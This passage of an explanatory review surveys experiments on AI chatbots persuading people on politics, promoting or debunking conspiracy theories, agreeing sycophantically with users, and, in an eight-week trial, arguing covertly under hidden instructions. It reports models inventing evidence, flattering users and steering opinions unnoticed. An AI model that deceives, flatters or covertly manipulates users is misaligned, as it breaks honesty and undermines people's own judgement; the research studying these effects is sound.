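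Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message when OpenAI's GPT-4o produced both, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, an advantage of about three to three and a half points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A three-point gap is easy to miss in a smaller study, so sample size may explain the disagreement.

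Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also varied how the chatbot argued. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the chatbot information about the participant added less than half a point. This is somewhat reassuring about chatbots that remember their users, although a year of conversations would reveal much more about a person than the few facts this chatbot was given.

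Automated checks rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate overall, but instructions to concentrate on information reduced accuracy. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under these instructions, compared with 78% under others. The inaccuracy itself did not seem to persuade people, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

A December 2025 *Nature* article by Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's support for candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The chatbot had instructions to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its case to the participant's preferences. According to AIhub's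 *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, about four times the effect of political advertisements.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and the chatbots persuaded voters in both. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people seldom changed whom they planned to vote for. A Trump supporter who rates Harris 10 out of 100 can move four points toward her and still not intend to vote for her. The shifts would matter most among people who were nearly undecided. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and a hidden attempt might work better or worse.

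### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion of this kind is only new if chatbots do it better, or more cheaply, than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants discussed a UK policy with either a chatbot or a human persuader, without being told which. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat on a non-political subject.

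| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Chatbots | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the chatbot that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the chatbots' average.

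Speed seems to explain the gap. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of around 54 words, while the chatbots produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the chatbots down and shortened their replies to match, the coached debaters tied with them. The slowed chatbots made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

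### False beliefs

If people respond to the amount of evidence and cannot check it as they read, a chatbot should be able to argue them into false beliefs as well as out of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it.

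With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

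Adding an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the decrease at about 11 points. With this instruction, the chatbot stopped promoting the theory in some conversations. It could still mislead by presenting true facts selectively, which is harder for a fact-checker to catch.

Newer models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when the researchers told them to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly declined and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. For the steering claim, this means a company's choices about training and instructions could matter more than how well its chatbot argues.

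When a second conversation immediately rebutted the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Outside the experiment, a misled user would have to come across the correction, and few would do so within minutes.

### Signing petitions and giving money

People can rate their views on a scale without acting on them, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured what people did. Across two experiments they collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. A chatbot urged each person in the treatment group to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs.

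The researchers observed four kinds of action. People could sign the petition by entering their name and email address on a separate page, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step as having signed. People could also give part of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition, click a screen repeatedly to earn it money, or send money they had raised to a different charity. The researchers measured support for the petition and the organisation only by asking people to rate it on seven-point scales.

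Petition signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Donations rose by about 8 pence per person. The gain on the clicking task was small, and it was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty. Stated support in the second experiment rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Support rose mainly among people who had not already been on the petition's side, while signatures rose mainly among people who had. A chatbot could therefore raise participation without changing anyone's opinion, and an opinion survey would not detect the effect.

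The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues calculated the correlation across only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other. In the second experiment, every strategy raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. The finding about prior supporters does not have this weakness, though it was exploratory.

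In the fourth of the 2026 experiments comparing chatbots with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Those who talked about the charity with a chatbot donated 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a professional canvasser donated about 7 pence more.

None of these experiments measured voting, meeting attendance or group membership. The petition was also one click away when the conversation ended, whereas voting usually requires remembering on another day and leaving the house.

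### Learning about politics

The chatbots in the experiments above were instructed to persuade. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, instead studied people using chatbots to look things up. They randomly assigned 1,147 UK adults to research political issues with a chatbot or an internet search engine. Each person researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19) and rated true and false statements about all four before and after. The two subjects they did not research served as the comparison.

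Doing research increased participants' belief in the true statements relative to the false ones by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The gain was nearly identical with chatbots and with search, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 0.13 points in either direction. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

Whichever tool they used, people agreed slightly more with progressive statements and slightly less with conservative ones after their research. The trial found no sign that researching a subject made people more or less likely to switch sides on it. It therefore supports the idea that chatbots inform people, but not the idea that they pull people toward the centre.

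Luettgau and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o either to persuade users or to agree with them. Neither version changed beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. Two features of the design may explain why this seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out when the researchers averaged belief in true and false statements. The control group also used a chatbot to research the same subjects, whereas control groups in the persuasion experiments talked about something else.

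The trial is unusual because it compares a chatbot with what people might otherwise have used. Someone who replaces a search engine with a chatbot may lose little political knowledge. The trial did not compare chatbots with conversations between people.

### Chatbots meant to reduce polarization

Several researchers have tried to use chatbots to make political opponents like each other more. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and wrote down their view. A chatbot then posed as a supporter of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party and agreed with them.

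Before the conversation, participants rated their own party an average of 47.5 points higher than the other party on the feeling thermometer. An agreeable chatbot aligned with the other party narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, mostly because participants felt warmer toward that party. A chatbot aligned with their own party that disagreed with them narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly because they felt less warm toward their own party. Both changes count as less affective polarization, though most people would see only the first as an improvement. Participants' positions on the issue did not change.

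Every group had a conversation, so some of the difference could come from the agreeing chatbot widening the gap in the comparison group. Participants also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, which would matter outside an experiment, where people can stop.

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue about a political issue. Some defended their own view and others argued against it. Most did so with a chatbot that took the other side, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Those who defended their own view against the chatbot became less polarised, by 0.27 standard deviations after a friendly discussion and 0.34 after a debate. Those who argued against their own view changed less, contrary to what the researchers expected from classroom debates.

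It is less clear that the chatbot itself caused the change. Participants who defended their own view to a chatbot warmed toward opponents somewhat more than those who defended it in an essay, but the difference was not quite statistically significant, and the essay group was small.

Zhu and colleagues are among the few to have measured political intolerance as well as feelings toward opponents. The chatbot made no clear difference to intolerance, so warmer feelings did not come with greater tolerance in this study. People who defended their own view to a chatbot also ended up less supportive of democratic norms than people who defended theirs in an essay.

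An earlier experiment, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), did find a gain in tolerance, but it used AI to help two people talk to each other. One person in a divisive online conversation had an assistant that suggested messages. Both people became more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views in public, and neither changed their policy positions. If that result holds up, chatbots' effect on tolerance may depend a good deal on whether they support or replace conversations with other people.

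### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these effects shrink within weeks. The table gives the experiments that checked.

| Experiment | Outcome | Right after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on UK policies | About 10 points with GPT-4o | 36% to 42% of the effect left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on UK policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
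| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations to charity | 21 pence of a £1 bonus | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | Gap in warmth toward the two parties | 3 to 5 points narrower | No detectable effect after at least four weeks |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Democrats' warmth toward Republicans | Warmer | 0.15 SD warmer after one week |

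In Lin's election experiments, about a third of the initial shift remained when the researchers contacted people again weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

Changes in opinions on policies seem to last longer than changes in feelings about parties, perhaps because people remember some of the facts. Feelings about the other party come from years of experience, and the news reinforces them every day.

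The 1.9-point effect that remained after several months could be as low as 0.4 points or as high as 3.3. For human persuaders, the remaining effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that any lasting effect makes it unlikely that participants were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But the small size of the remaining effect means that the immediate results in most of these experiments, taken alone, overstate the effect on opinion a few months later by several times.

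A shift in political views that disappears within a month can still affect a vote cast the next day. Americans' political conversations with Claude rose sharply on Election Day 2026.

### What one paid conversation leaves out

These experiments measure how a persuasive conversation changes people's opinions, but in ordinary life someone first has to want that conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Chatbots are cheap to run, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter using chatbots, compared with $100 using traditional methods.

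The effect on a whole population depends heavily on how many people would have such a conversation. If one person in a hundred ever had the kind that raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, signing would rise by about 0.2 points across the population. This assumes that people who choose such conversations respond like paid participants. But they may already agree with the cause, and the petition experiments suggest that it is easier to get such people to act and harder to change their opinions.

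Frequent conversations could produce a larger shift than a single one, and frequency matters most for heavy users. Suppose that a conversation on one subject moves a person 10 points and that 40% of any shift survives each month. With one such conversation a month, the person's total shift would eventually settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. The calculation assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful, since the chatbot would soon run out of new arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

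Regular use of AI could make people easier or harder to persuade. When Costello and colleagues combined their four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Someone who relies heavily on a chatbot may well be both trusting and experienced, so it is hard to predict how they would respond. These findings are also only correlations, and the participants were talking to an unfamiliar chatbot.

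These experiments also leave out competing messages. A participant hears one side for ten minutes, then answers the questions immediately. Outside the experiment, that person may see an opposing advertisement or ask another chatbot for the other side. In Lin's experiments, some chatbots argued for Harris and others for Trump. If both kinds reached the same voters, much of the effect would cancel out.

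Ordinary chatbots are also rarely instructed to win an argument. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use in an eight-week field experiment, covered in a later section, and included a one-conversation version for comparison.

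## Experiments with chatbots that agree with the user

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to argue for. In everyday use, a chatbot is more likely to agree with what the user already thinks. The hardening claim is that this agreement makes people more extreme, surer of themselves and less patient with opponents. Political scientists studied a similar question long before chatbots, by comparing people whose friends and colleagues mostly share their politics with people who hear more disagreement.

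### Agreement and disagreement between people

Much of the research on exposure to opposing political views comes from the political scientist Diana Mutz. *Cross-Cutting Social Networks* (Mutz, 2002) used a national survey about the people Americans discuss politics with. Respondents who heard more opposing views knew more of the reasons behind them and were more tolerant. Mutz also ran a laboratory experiment that varied whether people met views they shared or opposed, and its results suggest that the exposure itself increased tolerance. But *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* found that people with more disagreement around them took less part in politics. Mutz argues that like-minded friends confirm a person's views and encourage action, while disagreement raises doubts and makes political activity a risk to friendships.

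Mutz (2025), in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, repeated her 1996 survey in 2020. The average number of people with whom Americans discussed politics had risen from 1.66 to 2.01, almost entirely because they had more like-minded partners. The number of partners who disagreed with them hardly changed, yet tolerance, measured as willingness to uphold the civil liberties of disliked groups, fell by about 9%. In both years, people with more like-minded partners were less tolerant and more likely to vote. The number of partners who disagreed with them mattered much less, and Mutz writes that her earlier emphasis on it appears to have been misplaced.

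If Mutz is right, a chatbot could affect people's tolerance just by adding another voice that agrees with them, even if it doesn't keep them away from their opponents. A chatbot would be a large addition for someone who discusses politics with only two people. In 2020, 13% of Americans could not name anyone they discussed politics with, so a chatbot could be their only partner for such discussions.

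The survey results are correlations, and Mutz notes that intolerant people may prefer like-minded company. The prediction that an agreeing chatbot would raise participation is also less certain than the prediction that it would lower tolerance. A chatbot can remove a user's doubts about a candidate, but it can't make it less awkward to put up a campaign sign in front of neighbours who support the opponent.

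### Why chatbots agree so readily

As Summerfield and colleagues noted, training on people's ratings rewards agreement. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because a reply looks more helpful when it assumes the user is right. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that training a model to sound warmer can make it agree with users more. Companies also have a commercial incentive to make chatbots agreeable, because people go back to chatbots that agree with them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some versions of GPT-4o were "overly flattering or agreeable".

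How often chatbots agree with users depends on how researchers measure it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

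Anthropic used a stricter test of whether Claude would push back, hold its position and speak frankly. The company reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Politics has had less attention. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* tested models with political statements and different user profiles in Brazil. One small Llama model agreed more than 90% of the time whatever the profile, while a Gemma model agreed much less often and its answers varied more with the profile. Models also agreed less on contentious subjects such as security and welfare than on corruption.

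Chatbots do not seem to be getting more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend.

### Do people's opinions become more extreme?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, tests the hardening claim most directly, in three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, some with a version that affirmed their view, and some with a version that questioned it. A control group talked about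 owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the affirming chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme than in the control group, and the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Both shifts are much smaller than the 9.4 points by which chatbots told to persuade moved opinion in the largest UK trials. People with strong views have little room to become more extreme, which may partly explain the difference.

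GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The experiment therefore shows what an unusually agreeable chatbot can do, but it is much weaker evidence that everyday chatbots harden opinions.

The third experiment tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. Among chatbots that supplied facts, the agreeing one left people more extreme than the disagreeing one did. There was no such difference among chatbots that only validated or challenged people. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts made people's views more extreme. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms found a very small slant of this kind in what the answers emphasised.

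In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, participants' positions did not harden even when a chatbot from their own party agreed with them. But participants rated a summary of a view they had just written down, so many probably started close to full agreement, which would have made any hardening difficult to detect.

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the main evidence against the hardening claim. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Random assignment determined whether they then decided alone, talked to a chatbot with ordinary instructions, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

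The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. It nevertheless brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 SD, compared with people who decided alone. In a separate survey, 82% of 249 researchers had expected the chatbot to push them apart. The extra-sycophantic chatbot drew people together less but did not push them apart.

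The participants seem to have learned from the chatbot even though it agreed with them. Opinions converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept, or that extra thinking time explained the result.

Most of the 30 decisions had nothing to do with party politics, and few people hold long-standing views on questions such as how much to save. Someone who has held a firm view on abortion for twenty years may take less notice of a counterargument. The study is still a better guide to ordinary use than most, because it compared a chatbot of typical agreeableness with no chatbot. In both this study and the gun control experiment, an ordinary chatbot did not move people toward more extreme positions. An exceptionally agreeable one did so modestly on gun control but not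 on the economic decisions.

### Do people become more confident?

The evidence on confidence is stronger. In the gun control experiment, the affirming chatbot raised people's certainty by 4.04 points, more than it raised the extremity of their views. People can also grow more certain of a moderate position, which an average of their opinions would not show.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why agreement could raise confidence even in someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose Anna puts the chance that a new policing policy reduces crime at 60%, and Ben puts it at 40%. Studies of the policy disagree. Favourable studies are twice as likely to turn up if the policy works, and unfavourable ones are twice as likely if it doesn't.

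Anna's chatbot shows her three favourable studies. Each one doubles her odds that the policy works, raising them from 1.5 to 1 (60%) to 12 to 1 (about 92%). Ben's chatbot shows him three unfavourable studies, and his estimate falls from 40% to about 8%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to about 85. Both read real studies and made no error of logic, but they wrongly treated the studies as a fair sample.

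Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that when a chatbot generates examples to fit each user's current guess, each user grows more confident. The share of the population that believes each possibility stays the same, so the users as a group get no closer to the truth.

In one experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tried to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot then offered new sequences over two further rounds. When it offered even numbers at random, 29.5% of people found the rule. With the default version of GPT-5.1, which received no instructions about which sequences to choose, 5.9% did. The default chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one set up to confirm their guesses.

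If Anna and Ben knew that the chatbot would always find three studies that supported their views, they would learn nothing from the studies and would stay at 60% and 40%. Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results with a similar model, in which people allow for the amount of flattery they are used to and are misled only by flattery beyond that. Consistent with this, among people with opposite leanings, those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

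It is not clear whether people allow for a chatbot's tendency to agree with them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants easily noticed when a chatbot was flattering them, and rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations above the others on a sycophancy scale. But in the experiments on political topics, people described the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that people often called sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair". A user may notice the compliments without suspecting that the chatbot has left out evidence.

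Extra confidence can also be justified. In those of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks that had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 SD more accurate as well as more confident. Political questions seldom have a correct answer against which to check people's confidence.

### Quarrels, friends and advice

Most experiments on sycophancy have dealt with personal disputes. In two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The published paper covers 2,405 people, while an earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two of these experiments, with 1,604 people.

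After the live conversation, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

These experiments compared an approving chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may be because the critical chatbot made people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that a chatbot could encourage someone just by not objecting.

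Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, using software to remove validating language from its replies. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a conversation with an agreeing chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so this does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it does suggest that their results depend partly on the comparison with a critical chatbot.

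The main part of the paper is five studies with 3,075 people, all about personal advice. In the first, 228 people said they wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from AI, but valued practical information equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a chatbot that agreed with them or a neutral one. The agreeing chatbot scored 0.54 SD higher on emotional support and 0.73 SD higher on reassurance, but no higher on information.

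In the third study, 592 people said what they expected from a later conversation with a friend, relative or partner about the same problem. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). If the same happens with public affairs, someone who has complained to a chatbot about a housing scheme may see less reason to discuss it with their neighbours.

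In the fourth study, a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven rounds on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Many of the prompts described a questionable decision, so that agreeing could do some harm. The chatbot did not remember earlier conversations. The table compares the agreeing chatbot with the neutral one.

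| Outcome | With the agreeing chatbot | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) | 0.20 SD |
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | Weaker, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale | 0.19 SD |
| Gap between feeling understood by people and by the chatbot | Narrower (0.13 points against 0.56) | 0.25 SD |
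| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference | 0.03 SD |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference | 0.08 SD |
| Intellectual humility, or openness to being wrong | No detectable difference | 0.01 SD |

People still preferred friends and family as advisers, but by a smaller margin. Agreement alone was enough to shift where people take their problems, which is one part of heavy reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to making people feel as well understood as their friends did. The trial did not randomise how well understood people felt, so this explanation is less certain than the fall itself. The researchers had also planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory.

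The trial provides no evidence that people see others less often after three weeks with an agreeable chatbot. But with only about 340 people in each group, it could easily have missed a drop of 0.1 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues do not know whether the effects would grow or level off over months, and a chatbot that remembered its users might have a larger effect.

In the last study, 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, which were unlabelled, and chose the one they would like to continue with. The agreeing chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

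Conlon and Schwardmann found that the extra-sycophantic chatbot was less popular than the ordinary one, which seems to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues' result. But Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, while Ibrahim and colleagues offered neutral and critical alternatives. Together, the results suggest that people like some agreement but not too much. If so, companies have little reason to make chatbots neutral or more sycophantic.

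### Tolerance of political opponents

The hardening claim has the least support on tolerance, because almost nobody has tested it. No published experiment appears to have varied how much a chatbot agrees with people over several weeks and then measured whether they would hear out their political opponents or respect their opponents' rights. The three-week trial came closest by measuring intellectual humility, which did not change. But that does not settle the question of tolerance, because people can be humble about their own decisions and still want to stop an opponent from speaking.

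People who judge a disagreeing chatbot to be biased, as participants in the gun control experiment did, may judge a disagreeing colleague the same way. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* also asked people how willing they were to discuss politics again with the kind of partisan the chatbot had played. When the chatbot posed as a member of their own party, people were 0.23 points less willing on a five-point scale if it had disagreed with them in a single short conversation.

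Chatbots that disagree with users may prepare them better for talking to a person. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to one of three kinds of chatbot before an online discussion with someone else. Those whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions more than the others. This doesn't show that they became more tolerant of people who disagree with them, but the design is worth repeating in a trial that measures tolerance after the human conversation.

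### Don't friends and partisan media agree with us too?

Sceptics can reasonably reply that people have always surrounded themselves with people who agree with them. Cheng and colleagues' second experiment partly supports this view. They told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from AI. Sycophantic replies had about the same effect on participants' judgement either way, which suggests that a friend who always takes your side could do as much harm as a chatbot.

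Few friends agree with someone as reliably as a chatbot does. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of 11 models with human advisers suggests that chatbots agree considerably more often. Friends also know each other, hear the other side of the story and sometimes get annoyed. Baldassarri and de Jong (2025) found that people still discuss politics with close contacts from the other party, and that these discussions are associated with less hostility between parties. They argue that even brief contact with acquaintances from the other party, which a chatbot that agrees with its user does not offer, corrects distorted ideas about that party's supporters.

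Partisan media also differ from chatbots because a partisan television channel supports a party's positions, not the viewer's own. A Republican who favours abortion rights will hear plenty she disagrees with on conservative television, but a sycophantic chatbot could agree with her about both taxes and abortion. She might grow surer of her opinions without becoming more loyal to her party, and a study that measured only hostility between parties would not detect the change.

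The effect of a chatbot that agrees with the user depends on the views the user already encounters. It may change very little for people whose friends and news sources already agree with them. In 2020, cutting the amount of like-minded content on Facebook by a third had no detectable effect on users' attitudes.

An ordinary chatbot may even bring more disagreement than the sources it replaces. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 38% of the considerations that the sycophantic chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. Someone who used to discuss every election with a brother who votes the same way might hear more opposing arguments from such a chatbot than from his brother.

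## Randomised experiments that last weeks

Most of the experiments on persuasion and agreement lasted an hour or less. A few recent trials have followed people through days or weeks of chatbot use, which is closer to the experience of someone who relies on a chatbot. Only one tested whether political opinions changed. The others measured loneliness, attachment to the chatbot or what people read, so they are only indirect evidence about politics.

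### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues wanted to know how far a company could move its users' opinions by secretly telling its chatbot to take a side. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice conversations and a phone version, so that it would feel like a commercial product. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do tasks on the service, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

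The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue briefly against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI) whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. UBI is a regular payment that everyone would receive without conditions. A control group of 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 did the same for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

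Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to influence. Few Americans have a settled view of it, and it is related to everyday subjects such as jobs and household finances, so the chatbot would have many chances to bring it up. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. The table compares each kind of persuasion with a group that did not receive it.

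| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion toward the side argued | 0.034 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Votes gained in an imagined ballot on a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |
| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
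| Feeling that the chatbot was biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered in advance that they would test only for movement toward the side the chatbot argued for, which makes statistical significance easier to reach than testing for movement in either direction. They compare the effect with that of a campaign advertisement on how much people like a candidate.

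The tenfold gap between open and covert persuasion probably overstates the difference in lasting influence. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, but many had last encountered a covert argument days or weeks earlier. In the large UK persuasion trials, about 40% of the effect of one conversation survived a month. If the same share of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect survived, about 0.14 SD would remain, four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so there is no direct measure of how long either effect lasted.

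### Why the covert arguments did so little

Part of the explanation is that many people in the covert group never saw a mention of UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in that group to see at least one, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. Across the eight weeks, the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

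The effect on the people who were reached can be estimated in the same way as for the invented tax trial near the start. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% partly because some mentions of UBI did not argue for the assigned side. Dividing the average effect by that share gives

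0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

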